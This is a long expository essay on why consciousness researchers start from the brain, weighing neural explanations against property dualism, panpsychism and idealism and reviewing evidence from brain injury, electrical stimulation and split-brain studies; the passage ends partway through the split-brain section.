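# Why many consciousness researchers start from the brain: neural explanations and their non-physical rivals

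## What is in dispute: consciousness, the brain and the rival accounts

Consciousness, in the sense that most puzzles philosophers and neuroscientists, is experience, such as seeing a sunset, feeling the sting of a cut or having a tune stuck in one's head. Most scientists who study it take a brain-first approach. They look for the neural events that accompany particular experiences, and they postpone or exclude accounts on which the mind is more than physical. Some critics of this approach defend a non-physical account. Others offer no such account but doubt that facts about neurons will ever explain why anyone feels anything.

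In 1902 Charles Minot wrote in *Science* that the time had come to take up consciousness "as a strictly biological problem". Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) quote this line in *Consciousness science* as a sign of how early scientists recognised the core problem. Francis Crick and Christof Koch renewed the call in 1990. They sought the neural correlate of consciousness, meaning the minimal set of neural events jointly sufficient for a particular conscious experience.

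### Experience, and some things people confuse with it

When someone looks at a ripe tomato, light reaches the retina, the visual system sorts the wavelengths, and the person can report that the tomato is red. The red also looks a certain way to them. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is "something it is like" for a creature to be in a state, a phrase from Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper about bats. Even simple experiences count. *Identifying Consciousness in Other Creatures* gives the examples of a yellow afterimage and a ringing in the ears.

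Being awake is different from having experiences. Anaesthesia researchers separate the level of consciousness, which is roughly how alert someone is, from its content, which is what they experience. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Mechanisms of General Anesthetics Modulate Different Dimensions of Consciousness* gives the vegetative state as a case where level and content diverge, because patients open their eyes but nothing in their behaviour suggests that they experience anything. Dreaming is the reverse case, since dreamers have experiences while asleep.

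Attention is harder to separate from experience, but the concepts differ. A person reading in the kitchen may notice the hum of the refrigerator only when it stops. Researchers disagree about whether the person heard it all along, a question that would not arise if attending and experiencing were the same thing. The difference also matters in experiments. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* points out that a neuroscientist who compares sleep with waking will look at other aspects of brain function than one who compares attended with unattended stimuli. The philosopher Ned Block also distinguished phenomenal consciousness from what he called access consciousness, the availability of some content for reasoning, speech and action.

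*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a study of how one might judge whether a machine is conscious, treats intelligence and consciousness as separate in principle. There is no logical reason why a good problem-solver must feel anything, and a newborn can feel the pain of colic without being good at solving problems.

### The hard problem and the mapping problem

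The philosopher David Chalmers gave the central puzzle its modern name, the "hard problem" of consciousness. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), he contrasted it with a group of "easy" problems, such as explaining how people discriminate between stimuli, report their mental states, focus their attention and differ when awake from when asleep. He called these problems easy because each concerns a function, and scientists explain a function by finding the mechanism that performs it. He still expected the details to take a century or two to work out.

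Chalmers compares consciousness with genes. Once biologists had shown how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, nobody could sensibly complain that they had not shown how DNA manages to be a gene, because being a gene just is doing that job. But if neuroscientists had a complete account of how the brain detects, classifies and reports the tomato's colour, someone could still ask, without misusing any words, why this activity comes with an experience of red. The hard problem is to explain why any experience at all accompanies physical processes. Chalmers went on to argue that no purely physical account could do this, because one can coherently conceive of the same processes without the experience. Physicalists dispute that step.

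The mapping problem is the question of which physical or functional organisation goes with which experiences, such as why one pattern of activity goes with red and another with green, or why orange looks closer to red than to blue. Chalmers thought an account of the discriminations the visual system makes could plausibly explain how colour experiences relate to one another, if we take for granted that there are colour experiences. What the neuroscientist Anil Seth calls the "real problem" of consciousness is closely related to the mapping problem.

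Nearly all neuroscientific work in this field bears on the mapping problem. Some neuroscientists hope that enough progress there will make the hard problem fade, as questions about a vital spirit faded once biochemists understood metabolism. Chalmers rejected the comparison. He argued that people had proposed the vital spirit to explain certain functions and could drop it when something else explained them, but that experience is itself the thing that needs explaining and so can't be dropped in the same way.

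### The positions, and what each makes of the brain

Robert Lawrence Kuhn, who trained in neurophysiology and hosts the television series *Closer To Truth*, has collected a large number of theories of consciousness. *A landscape of consciousness* (Kuhn, 2024) sorts them into ten categories, ordered roughly from most to least physical: materialism, non-reductive physicalism, quantum theories, integrated information theory (which identifies consciousness with a system's integrated cause-effect structure), panpsychisms, monisms, dualisms, idealisms, theories drawn from anomalous and altered states, and challenges to the other categories. Materialism alone has ten subcategories, each with seven to fourteen theories, including Stephen Grossberg's adaptive resonance theory and Robin Carhart-Harris's entropic brain hypothesis. The online version at Closer To Truth now lists about 500 theories in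 11 categories.

That figure is a poor guide to how many theories are worth testing in a laboratory, because Kuhn set out to collect theories rather than judge them and did not require them to be scientifically testable. It does show how freely people theorise about consciousness. Six positions cover most of the dispute over the brain-first approach.

Physicalism is the view that everything, including consciousness, is physical or is determined by the physical facts. In the strictest version, seeing the tomato's red is identical to a certain pattern of neural activity. In looser versions, the physical facts determine the mental facts, so no possible world could be physically the same as ours but differ in who feels what. In every version, the brain's activity, together with whatever body and surroundings it needs, is enough for experience.

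Substance dualism is the view that mind and matter are two different kinds of thing. René Descartes gave it its classic form in 1641. Two years later, Elisabeth of Bohemia asked him how an immaterial mind could move a body, and dualists have never given an answer that satisfied their critics. Substance dualists see the brain as an instrument the mind uses to sense the world and move the body. The related filter hypothesis holds that the brain transmits or limits consciousness rather than producing it.

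Property dualism is the view that there is only one kind of thing, but that it has both physical properties and non-physical ones, which are experiences. Laws of nature connect the two. Chalmers defended a version in 1995 under the name "naturalistic dualism". On his account, the brain matters a great deal because its states determine, by law, which experiences occur. But those laws are additions to physics, and nobody could derive them from physics alone.

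Panpsychism is the view that the basic constituents of matter have some form of experience. An electron's experience would be extremely slight and would not include anything like thoughts. The brain would then organise these tiny experiences into the unified experience of a person. Panpsychists themselves regard explaining how this could happen, known as the combination problem, as their main difficulty.

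Idealism is the view that reality is fundamentally mental and that matter is how it appears. On this view, a brain is roughly what someone's mental life looks like to an observer. Idealists don't need to explain how matter gives rise to mind, but they do need to explain why a mental world consistently follows laws and why everyone perceives the same objects in it.

Functionalism is the view that a state is mental because of what it does, regardless of what it is made of. Chandaria and colleagues compare this to a heart, which is anything that pumps blood, whether it is made of muscle, plastic or titanium. On this view, the brain has the right organisation for consciousness, but other systems could have it too. Biological naturalism, which the philosopher John Searle championed, holds instead that consciousness is a biological phenomenon that depends on causal powers of living tissue, so copying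 the brain's organisation in another material might not be enough.

These labels overlap. Functionalists are usually physicalists, but they need not be, and some philosophers state panpsychism as a form of property dualism. Physicalists and property dualists can agree that in our world no experience ever changes without a change in the brain, but they disagree about whether this could have been otherwise. Physicalists hold that the physical facts necessitate the experience, while property dualists hold that a law of nature links the two, so a world with different laws could have the same brains and no experiences. A perfect correlation between brain states and experiences, if neuroscientists ever found one, would therefore be compatible with both views.

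Property dualists and substance dualists also tend to disagree about whether the mind acts on neurons. Chalmers wrote that physical laws seem to form a closed system, and that his psychophysical laws would not interfere with it. This is close to the principle of causal closure, which states that every physical event with a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. Dualists who follow Descartes in holding that the mind acts on the brain have to deny this principle.

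### A rule for research and a claim about the world

The advice to study neurons first is a methodological claim about how to do research, whereas the view that consciousness is physical is a metaphysical claim about what consciousness ultimately is. Many neuroscientists accept both, and it is easy to infer one from the other, but neither implies the other.

Chalmers argued that experience is something over and above the physical, but in the same paper he called it "reasonable" for scientists to isolate the neural substrate of experience. Almost everyone accepts that experience arises somehow from brain processes, he wrote, so it makes sense to find out which ones. He thought this strategy was incomplete because it would not explain why those processes give rise to experience. Koch, at the time, recommended the same method while leaving the metaphysics open. In a 1992 interview that Chalmers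 quotes, Koch proposed to "first forget about the really difficult aspects, like subjective feelings", which might have no scientific solution, and to work on visual awareness.

Conversely, a physicalist who is also a functionalist may prefer to study the mind's architecture first and leave the neurons for later. Bernard Baars developed his global workspace theory in much this way, in cognitive psychology, as a model of a central exchange that makes information available to many specialised processors. Some people are also materialists for reasons unrelated to neuroscience. Kuhn describes Peter van Inwagen, a Christian metaphysician who holds that human beings are wholly material and who also expects the resurrection of the dead. Van Inwagen reached his materialism through philosophical argument and a reading of the Old and New Testaments.

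Chandaria and colleagues argue that research on the mapping problem requires only one metaphysical assumption, that there is a discoverable, lawlike relation between a system's organisation and its experience. Physicalists, idealists, panpsychists and property dualists can all accept this, as can substance dualists who believe in laws connecting mind and body. The assumption rules out dualism without such laws, and also mysterianism, Colin McGinn's position that the link exists but human minds cannot grasp it. Chandaria and colleagues also exclude epiphenomenalism, the view that experiences have no effects, because experiences without effects would leave no evidence. They do not claim that any of these views is false, only that they are useless as a starting point for this kind of inquiry.

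Chalmers's property dualism is hard to classify. It passes the test because it includes laws, but may fail it as a form of epiphenomenalism. If physics is closed, as he supposed, and experience is an addition to physics, it is hard to see how experience could affect anyone's behaviour. Most versions of dualism, panpsychism and idealism would still allow research on the brain, so no one can set these views aside merely on the ground that they would make it impossible.

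### Speculative and non-physical are different complaints

Kuhn orders accounts of consciousness from most to least physical, which is different from ordering them by how speculative they are. An account is non-physical if it claims that something exists beyond the physical world, while how speculative it is depends on how far it goes beyond the evidence.

Quantum accounts best show the difference between a speculative theory and a non-physical one. The mathematician Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that consciousness arises from quantum events in microtubules, tiny protein cylinders inside neurons. Their proposal is highly speculative because it depends on a theory of how quantum states collapse that physicists do not yet have. But Kuhn says Penrose places consciousness beyond today's physics, not beyond physics itself, and concedes that quantum theories,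 and perhaps panpsychism, could be classed as materialist. Hameroff complicates this classification by adding "proto-conscious" moments throughout the universe. Chalmers raised the same objection to quantum theories as to neural ones: one can still ask why these processes should give rise to experience.

Quantum accounts of consciousness are not always physical accounts, either. DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, point to work by Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen reviving the old idea that consciousness triggers the collapse of the quantum state. This idea uses consciousness to explain a physical event, rather than the reverse.

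Property dualism is non-physical, but it is not lawless or spooky. Chalmers wanted to add new basic properties and laws to account for experience, as James Clerk Maxwell had done in physics when he could not explain electromagnetism in mechanical terms. Chalmers admitted that such theories will always be partly speculative, because no experiment can show one person's experience directly to another. His view is therefore open to both complaints, but for separate reasons.

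Leading neural theories can also be accused of speculation. In the early 1990s Crick and Koch suggested that the basis of consciousness lay in cortical oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz, which might bind the colour and shape of an object into one percept. This was a conjecture, even though everything it proposed was physical. Today's best-known candidates include global neuronal workspace theory, a neural descendant of Baars's model, on which a content becomes conscious when it is broadcast widely across the brain. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, who are all committed to the scientific programme, describe an "uneasy stasis" in the field. They cite an analysis by Yaron and colleagues, which found that only 35% of experiments bearing on theories of consciousness were designed in advance to test a theory's predictions, 7% tested more than one theory, and 15% ended up challenging a theory. When most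 experiments support whichever theory their designers had in mind, that support is weak evidence for the theory.

A workspace theorist can fairly reply that their theory concerns events people can record, and that a good experiment could soon count against it. This testability is a real advantage over a proposed law linking brain states to non-physical properties, and a brain-first researcher who wants to set the rivals aside has to argue from it. It isn't enough to call the rivals speculative, because a good deal of neuroscience could be rejected for the same reason.

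## The methodological arguments for starting from neurobiology

Brain-first researchers have arguments besides testability, concerning which questions people can work on now, what follows from ignorance, how past mysteries were resolved, what control over experience would show, and how little experimenters need to assume about metaphysics. The same people often use several of these arguments together. All of them give some reason to study the brain, but only the argument from past mysteries is also meant to show that consciousness is probably physical.

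### Beginning with questions that experiments can reach

Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, complained that most neuroscientists and cognitive scientists never mentioned consciousness. They blamed this partly on behaviourism, the school of psychology that had studied only observable behaviour, and partly on most researchers seeing no useful way to study the subject. Their own approach began by setting some disputes aside.

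They declined to define consciousness, because a definition written before anyone understands the subject is likely to mislead. They put off asking what consciousness is for, since it is odd to worry about its function while still vague about what it is. They would not discuss whether octopuses or fruit flies are conscious, and they left self-consciousness, the will, hypnosis and lucid dreaming for later. They also set aside qualia, the felt qualities of experience, including the question of whether two people see the same red. They expected to return to that question. They thought that if someone found the exact neural correlate of seeing red in a human brain, it might become plausible that two people see it alike.

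At any moment, some of the brain's activity goes with consciousness and some does not, and experimenters could investigate the difference. Crick and Koch wanted to know where the relevant neurons are, whether they are of a particular type, and whether anything is special about their connections or the way they fire. They admitted that choosing vision as the test case was somewhat arbitrary, but monkeys and people have similar visual systems, and researchers had already studied vision in detail.

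The choice depends on an assumption they called tentative, that pain, vision and the other forms of consciousness share one basic mechanism or a few. If that is right, a finished theory of visual awareness would explain most of how the other forms work, but it would explain little about why a cut hurts if pain works quite differently.

This is a good argument for starting with experiments on vision. It does not show that the postponed questions are unimportant, or that neuroscientists will eventually be able to answer them. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers complained of a "bait-and-switch", in which an author opens with the mystery of experience and closes with a theory of something easier, such as how people report their mental states. Crick and Koch proposed that oscillations bind information and hold it in short-term memory. Chalmers replied that even if they do,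 nobody has explained why binding and storing information should come with experience, and he suspected that the brain also binds information unconsciously. Researchers who openly set qualia aside avoid the bait-and-switch, but they can't later claim to have explained qualia.

Crick and Koch also made a much stronger claim, that in the long run only explanations at the neural level can solve the problem. They argued that psychologists treat the mind as a black box, varying the inputs and observing the outputs, and that this never leads to a unique answer about what is inside. Two computer programs can sort the same list by different steps, and someone who sees only the lists can't tell which program is running. Patricia Churchland, a philosopher who turned to neuroscience in the 1970s, made a similar case in *Can Neurobiology Teach us Anything about Consciousness?* (1995). She compared neuroscience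 to reverse engineering, where someone who lacks the plans of a device takes it apart. She recommended studying molecules, networks, brain areas and behaviour at the same time, rather than starting with molecules and working upwards, so that findings at each level could correct ideas at the others.

The black-box argument works well against a psychology that ignores the brain, but it has no force against property dualists, who want to understand the brain as much as anyone. Recording from every neuron also would not by itself show whether experience depends on the cells' chemistry, their wiring or the computation they carry out.

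### Failing to imagine a mechanism

Many people feel that no amount of detail about neurons could explain experience. In *The Hornswoggle Problem*, Churchland (1996) argued that this feeling does not show that neuroscience will fail. She considered it an argument from ignorance to conclude that scientists can never explain a phenomenon because they understand very little about it now. Adding "I cannot imagine how anyone could explain it" does not help, because that is a psychological fact about the speaker. Churchland's high school biology teacher could not imagine how living things could come from dead molecules, and concluded that chemistry would never explain life. Aristotle could not imagine how a complex organism could come from a fertilised egg.

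People are also bad at guessing which problems are hard. Before the twentieth century, astronomers expected more data to clear up a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but explaining it took Einstein's physics. Finding out what stars are made of looked hopeless, since nobody could fetch a sample, until physicists learned to work it out from starlight. Before 1953, many biologists thought they would have to work out how proteins fold before they could learn how parents pass on traits. The structure of DNA explained the basics of heredity first, and protein folding was still unsolved when Churchland wrote.

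She also doubted that people are reporting a real difference when they say they can imagine a neural mechanism for one thing but not for another. Someone who claims to be able to imagine how the brain coordinates the senses with movement usually has in mind only that sensory neurons affect other neurons, which affect the ones that drive the muscles. At that level of detail, it is just as easy to imagine a mechanism for consciousness.

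This argument removes a reason for giving up on a neural explanation, but it doesn't give a reason to expect success, because our ignorance supports neither prediction. It also undermines an objection to substance dualism that physicalists have favoured since Elisabeth of Bohemia raised it, which is that nobody can conceive how an immaterial mind would move a body. By Churchland's standard, this shows only the limits of what the critics can conceive. To support the objection, physicalists need evidence that nothing immaterial does move the body.

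Colin McGinn, whom Churchland had accused of this fallacy, denied committing it. Reviewing a later book of hers in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that he had never inferred permanent ignorance from present ignorance. He claimed that specific features of consciousness and of human intelligence make us ill-equipped to understand consciousness. His examples of such limits were a blind man who does not know what colour is and will not find out while he remains blind, and a person who can hold seven digits in memory and will never memorise a thousand.

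McGinn is right that an argument of this form involves no fallacy. But psychologists know about the limit on memory because they have measured it, and nobody has measured a limit on what people can understand about consciousness. The analogies show what such a limit would be like, but McGinn needs separate arguments that there is one. He also concedes that it is entirely possible that neuroscientists will discover which brain activities give rise to consciousness. He doubts only that the discovery will explain how electrical activity in cells could do this.

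Chalmers gave a different reply in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, saying that facts about what he can't imagine play no part in his argument. He took up Churchland's example of coordinating the senses with movement. Nobody knows the mechanism, but everyone knows that explaining it would mean showing how information from different senses comes together and guides action. Chalmers did not regard experience as a function, so he saw no guarantee that this kind of account would explain it.

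Churchland objected that Chalmers's way of dividing up the problems begs the question. This is a better objection than pointing out that neuroscience is young, which does not answer him. Some researchers suspect that attention and short-term memory are part of what consciousness is, and she thought that if those researchers are wrong, the facts should show it, not "an arm-chair definition". Chalmers answered that he allows for close links between such functions and experience. In his view, attention has both a functional and an experiential side, and his question is why they go together. So they still disagree about whether explaining all the functions would explain experience. The same disagreement lies behind Churchland's replies to thought experiments about zombies and about Mary, the scientist who knows everything about colour vision but has not seen colour.

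### Animal spirits, vital forces and the record so far

In Churchland's telling, William Harvey made progress on the heart by asking how much blood it pumps in an hour instead of where the body concocts its "animal spirits", and physiologists stopped invoking the spirits. Biologists found molecular mechanisms that explain life without the special force that vitalists thought living things needed. McGill University's *When the History of Science Sheds Light on the Philosophy of Mind* presents the neurobiological models of consciousness proposed since the early 1990s as an attempt to repeat this success, but adds that nobody can yet be certain it will work.

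This argument is an induction. Many phenomena once seemed to need something beyond ordinary matter and turned out not to, so consciousness probably doesn't need it either. If the induction is good, it not only supports a research policy but also makes physicalism more probable. How much more probable depends on how similar consciousness is to the earlier cases.

Chalmers thinks consciousness is a very different case from life. The vitalists, he wrote, always asked how a mere physical system could reproduce, adapt and organise itself, and biochemists answered by showing how. The vitalists did not ask why life accompanies these functions. Hardly anyone doubts that neurons can tell colours apart or produce speech, so showing that they can would not remove people's doubts about consciousness.

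His discussion of heat is more damaging to the induction. Physicists explained how heat expands metals, passes from one substance to another and starts fires. They reasonably left the question of why hot things feel hot to whoever would one day explain consciousness. So the physics of heat succeeded partly by setting experience aside, as did the physics of light, which does not explain what it is like to see. A long list of such successes gives little guidance about experience, since the explanations left it out.

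The philosopher Brian Garrett disagrees, arguing in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness* (2006) that the comparison with vitalism has merit. His earlier paper, *Vitalism and Teleology in the Natural Philosophy of Nehemiah Grew* (2003), gives one reason to doubt that vitalists cared only about functions. Grew, a naturalist, wrote in 1701 that life is incorporeal, and he rejected the idea that it is a property added to matter. This sounds more like a belief that life is something over and above what bodies do than a puzzle about how bodies reproduce. If some vitalists believed that, people have been wrong at least once in feeling sure that a phenomenon goes beyond its functions.

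Grew is only a partial counterexample, though. He wrote long before anyone could explain reproduction mechanically, so it is hard to know whether he would have kept his belief after learning how cells divide. The history weakens Chalmers's account of the vitalists, but the main difference between the cases remains. Each of us seems to have evidence of our own experience that does not depend on any theory of the brain, whereas nobody had comparable evidence of a life beyond growing, feeding and reproducing.

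The philosopher of science Karl Popper and the neurophysiologist John Eccles made a well-known complaint about arguments from future success. Their book *The Self and its Brain* defended the view that mind and brain act on each other. Popper's section on *The New Promissory Materialism* criticized a narrower claim than the term "promissory materialism" now suggests. Some materialists predicted that as brain research advanced, people would gradually stop talking about thoughts and experiences, as they had stopped talking about witches, and that the mind-body problem would then disappear. Popper answered that one can't abolish cats by ceasing to talk about them. He called the prediction a baseless prophecy, since its proponents had not surveyed the brain research it was supposed to rest on, and compared it to "a cheque drawn against his future prospects". Eccles used "promissory materialism"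 more broadly. Theosophy Northwest's *John Eccles on Mind and Brain* quotes him applying it to the claim that neural activity will eventually account for the whole spiritual world, which he called a superstition.

The charge is fair against anyone who counts an explanation that does not yet exist as evidence for physicalism. It has little force against a decision about what to study, because a person can record from neurons without predicting that neurons will be enough to explain consciousness. Churchland wrote that whether science will reduce psychology to neurobiology is an empirical question. She and her husband, the philosopher Paul Churchland, did expect neuroscience to revise or replace some everyday categories, perhaps including belief and desire, which is close to what Popper attacked. But her prediction had some basis, because she could point to revisions already under way. For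 example, researchers had used recordings of brain activity to divide sleep into distinct stages. Popper and Eccles also lacked an explanation. In the abstract of their book, they concede that very little is known about how mind and brain interact and that they cannot solve the mind-body problem.

### Explaining, predicting and controlling experience

Anil Seth defends the brain-first approach by arguing that researchers can make progress on the material basis of consciousness without explaining why it exists at all. He wrote this in the essay that introduced his "real problem", excerpted in NeuroBanter's *The real problem* (2016). *Beast Machines and Hallucination Networks*, Technology Networks' report on a talk he gave in 2021, gives his aim as finding out how mechanisms in the brain and body "explain, predict and control properties of consciousness".

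This requires more than correlations. When someone goes under a general anaesthetic, many things in the brain and body change along with consciousness, so a list of changes does not show which one mattered. In an interview with Sobrado (2024), *Anil Seth on the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, Seth illustrated a better approach with Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi's argument that every experience is both unified and informative. If that is right, the brain's activity should have both features when a person is conscious and may lose them when the person is not. Researchers can define the two features mathematically and look for them. Finding them would link a property of experience to a matching property of the brain and give researchers some idea of why the two go together.

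His other examples concern what people experience. In *Anil Seth on the predictive brain and how to study consciousness* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he described computer models of perception in which the brain predicts what is out there and corrects its predictions against sensory signals. His group disrupts these models in different ways to imitate the hallucinations of psychedelics, Parkinson's disease and dementia. If one kind of disruption reproduces one kind of hallucination, researchers have a possible explanation for why that experience takes the form it does, and they can look for the same disruption in patients. They can also change the sensory feedback a person gets from their own body and see whether the feeling of owning that body changes as the theory predicts.

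An intervention of this kind is better evidence than a correlation because it helps rule out the possibility that brain activity and experience vary together only because something else affects both. Successful control would show that a mechanism affects some property of experience, but not why there is any experience at all. Seth acknowledges this limit in his own preferred theory, which he says "does not tell you why a thing is conscious".

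Like some others, he hopes that the hard problem will fade as this work goes on. He points out that biologists stopped treating life as one big mystery once they could explain its various properties separately. He also suspects that we set a higher standard for consciousness than for anything else. People expect an explanation of their own experience to feel intuitively right, though they don't expect this of an explanation of a black hole.

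That may be true, but the comparison with life has the same weaknesses here as in the argument from the track record. Churchland's point about imagination also creates a difficulty for Seth. If our sense of mystery is only a fact about us, losing it wouldn't show that anyone had answered the hard problem. People might just have got used to the problem, and Seth would need some way to tell which had happened.

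### One finding under four views

Seth told Sobrado that his approach is metaphysically neutral. Chandaria, Seth and colleagues defend this claim more generally in their September 2026 paper, where they assume only that there is a discoverable, lawlike mapping from organisation to experience.

The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that helps coordinate movement, contains about three-quarters of the neurons in a human brain. Yet it doesn't seem to have much to do with consciousness, as Seth remarks in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. He suggests that consciousness depends on how neurons are organised, since it can't depend simply on how many there are.

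A physicalist will say that some patterns of neural activity are experiences, or are enough to determine them, and that the patterns in the cerebellum are not of the right kind. A property dualist will say that the laws of nature attach experiences to certain kinds of organisation, and that the cerebellum has a different kind. A panpsychist will say that the particles in the cerebellum have faint experiences, like all other particles, but that nothing there organises these into part of a person's experience. The finding therefore gives panpsychists a clue to the combination problem. An idealist thinks that the cerebellum, like everything else, is the appearance of something mental, but still needs to distinguish a person's rich experience from whatever goes on behind the appearance of a rock, and can take the cerebellum as a clue to the difference.

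All four can now agree that the next experiment should look for what other parts of the brain have that the cerebellum lacks. This agreement doesn't require any of them to have predicted the finding about the cerebellum or to give up a view because of it.

Neutrality of this sort justifies looking for a mapping, but it does not by itself justify looking in the brain first. The properties Chandaria and colleagues want researchers to examine include a system's behaviour, computations, causal structure and relation to its surroundings, as well as its physical make-up. A researcher who starts with neurons needs a further reason, such as Crick and Koch's argument about black boxes, or the practical point that people can describe their experiences while someone records from their brains.

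### Why some views have to wait outside

Several accounts fail the test that Chandaria and colleagues set. Suppose that minds exist but no law connects them to bodies. Two people could then have identical brains in identical surroundings, and one could be in pain while the other felt nothing. By hypothesis, they would behave alike and look alike under any scanner, so no investigator could tell which one was in pain. The same problem arises if it is a brute fact whether a given system has a point of view, a position Chandaria and colleagues call primitivism about subjecthood.

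Epiphenomenalism raises a different difficulty, because it holds that pain does not cause anyone to say "that hurts". Physical causes alone produce the words, and would have produced them without the pain. But researchers learn what people feel mainly from what people say and do, so the experiences themselves would not have produced the evidence for any mapping between brain states and experiences. An epiphenomenalist might answer that a brain state causes both the pain and the words, so the words can still indicate pain, just as a falling barometer indicates a storm it does not cause. But we learned to trust barometers by observing storms, and nobody can observe another person's pain except through its supposed signs. Checking one's own case does not obviously help, because on this view the pain does not cause one's memory of having found a match either.

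Mysterianism also fails the test, though it is doubtful that McGinn himself belongs on the list. He allows that scientists may discover which brain activities give rise to consciousness, which is most of what is needed to solve the mapping problem. He denies only that we can understand how they do so, a question Chandaria and colleagues had already set aside as part of the hard problem.

None of this shows that the excluded views are false. The paper assumes that a mapping exists because the enquiry depends on one, much as a detective assumes that a crime left traces. That dependence is not evidence that the mapping exists. Chandaria and colleagues mention separate problems with the excluded views, such as explaining how a mind that no law connects to the body could affect it.

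Experimental results can still bear on some of these views. If experience and brain activity had no lawful connection, every stable regularity between them would be a coincidence, so finding many such regularities would count heavily against lawless dualism. Epiphenomenalism is harder to test because epiphenomenalists expect exactly the same behaviour and brain recordings as everyone else.

### What a complete map would do for physicalism

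Neutrality also limits what physicalists can claim from their successes. A piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it was more likely on the first than on the second. For physicalism and property dualism, with M standing for a successful mapping between brain states and experiences, the rule is:

odds after finding M = odds before × P(M given physicalism) / P(M given property dualism)

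Both views lead us to expect lawful connections, so the fraction is close to one and the odds barely change. The same holds for the lawful versions of panpsychism and idealism. Even if neuroscientists completed the map, down to the shade of red a person sees, the map alone would give physicalism no special support against these rivals.

Physicalists usually appeal to simplicity here. Churchland compares consciousness with heat. Physicists say that the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its moving molecules, not something further that the motion causes. Churchland found a Betty Crocker microwave cookbook that mistakenly treated heat as a separate effect, produced by friction when fast-moving molecules rub together. A person could keep treating heat as something extra, but their account would be more complicated and would fit badly with the rest of physics. Likewise, if pain always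 occurs with a certain kind of neural activity, the simplest hypothesis may be that they are the same thing.

Chalmers objects that other scientific identities leave no such gap. Biologists who know what DNA does can conclude that stretches of it are genes without any further hypothesis, but nobody can work out in this way that a pattern of neural firing is a pain. Physicalists who assert that it is one have to add the identity as a basic assumption, which he thinks amounts to a property dualist's law under a different name.

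Physicalism may still have an advantage because it posits one kind of property, while property dualism posits two. But this argument from simplicity doesn't depend on any neural data. Researchers who invite property dualists and idealists to take part because the experiments don't depend on who is right can't later claim that the results defeat those views.

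## Brain injury, stimulation and anaesthesia: what dependence on the brain shows

Property dualists expect experience to follow the brain closely, so a complete map of how the two correspond would not count against their view. It would be a bigger problem for substance dualists and supporters of the filter hypothesis. If the mind is a separate thing that uses the brain, or that the brain merely lets through, one might expect some of it to stay the same when the brain changes. Doctors have recorded what happens to experience when injuries, operations, electric currents and drugs change the brain.

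### Losing colour, losing faces

Damage to the underside of the brain, towards the back, can cause cerebral achromatopsia, the loss of colour vision with much of the rest of sight intact. Unlike in ordinary colour blindness, the colour-sensitive cells in the eyes still work. In the 1980s Oliver Sacks and Robert Wasserman described a painter who lost all colour vision after a car accident. Tomato juice looked black to him, he could no longer imagine colours, and he dreamed in black and white. If the accident had only cut the connection between his eyes and a separate mind, that mind should still have been able to picture red.

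People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, can't tell one face from another, though they may see everything else normally. Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues, in *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus* (2014), review earlier cases in which the damage was on both sides of the brain or only on the right. But injuries vary from patient to patient and usually spread beyond any one structure, so it is hard to tell which part of the damage caused the face blindness.

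### Changing a face with an electric current

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes on the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where the seizures start. The electrodes stay in place for days, and while the patient is awake, doctors can pass a small current through them and ask what happens. Two of the electrodes in one patient, Ron Blackwell, lay a centimetre apart over two patches of the right fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, that respond more to faces than to other things. When the neurologist Josef Parvizi switched on the current, Blackwell told him, "You just turned into somebody else." Medical Xpress' *Precisely targeted electrical brain stimulation alters perception of faces, study finds* (2012) reports that the face went back to normal as soon as the current stopped.

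Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012) report in *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception* that two controls, pretending to stimulate and stimulating a nearby pair of electrodes, had no effect. Objects in the room looked the same throughout. Blackwell could still name pictures of famous people about as well as before, so the current seems to have changed how faces looked without much affecting his ability to identify them.

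Blackwell was one of ten patients Rangarajan and colleagues tested, five with electrodes on the right side of the brain and five on the left. All five on the right saw faces change, and one said the doctor looked almost like a cat. None of the five on the left saw faces change, although many of the left-hand sites had responded strongly to faces in recordings. Four of those patients saw things like sparkles or moving balls of light, and one noticed nothing. A researcher who had only recorded from these brains would probably have concluded that both sides play the same role in how faces look.

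Parvizi's group has also surveyed the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, more widely. *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation* (Fox, Baek and colleagues, 2020) reports on 1,537 sites in 67 patients. Stimulation produced an effect at 573 of them, or 37%. The rate was about 55% in areas for touch and movement and 52% in visual areas, but only 21% in the default network, a set of areas involved in memory and mind-wandering. Effects in sensory areas also tended to be simpler. Patients reported something in only 11 of 116 sham trials, five of them with the same patient, so suggestion can't explain most of the results.

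The silent sites are harder to interpret, because a current is a crude signal and may fail to produce an experience that depends on a complicated pattern of firing. In 2012 Laure Mazzola, Jean Isnard and François Mauguière reported that only 1.4% of 4,160 stimulations across the cortex caused pain. The painful sites clustered in the posterior insula and the tissue next to it, deep in a fold at the side of the brain, which suggests that a small part of the cortex does matter for pain. The rarity of pain is what one might expect if feeling originates in the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord, as the neuropsychologist Mark Solms and some other researchers think. But most of the default network is silent too, so the lack of pain at other sites is weak evidence that the cortex has nothing to do with pain.

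### Cutting the brain in two

The corpus callosum is the thick bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons have occasionally cut it to stop seizures from spreading. Each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, so Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others, from the 1960s on, could test the two hemispheres separately in these patients. When shown an object on the left, patients often said they had seen nothing, yet picked it out with the left hand. A patient known as Joe, shown the word "Texas" on the left, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand and couldn't explain why. The left hemisphere mostly controls speech, so it looked as if a second, silent perceiver had read the word.

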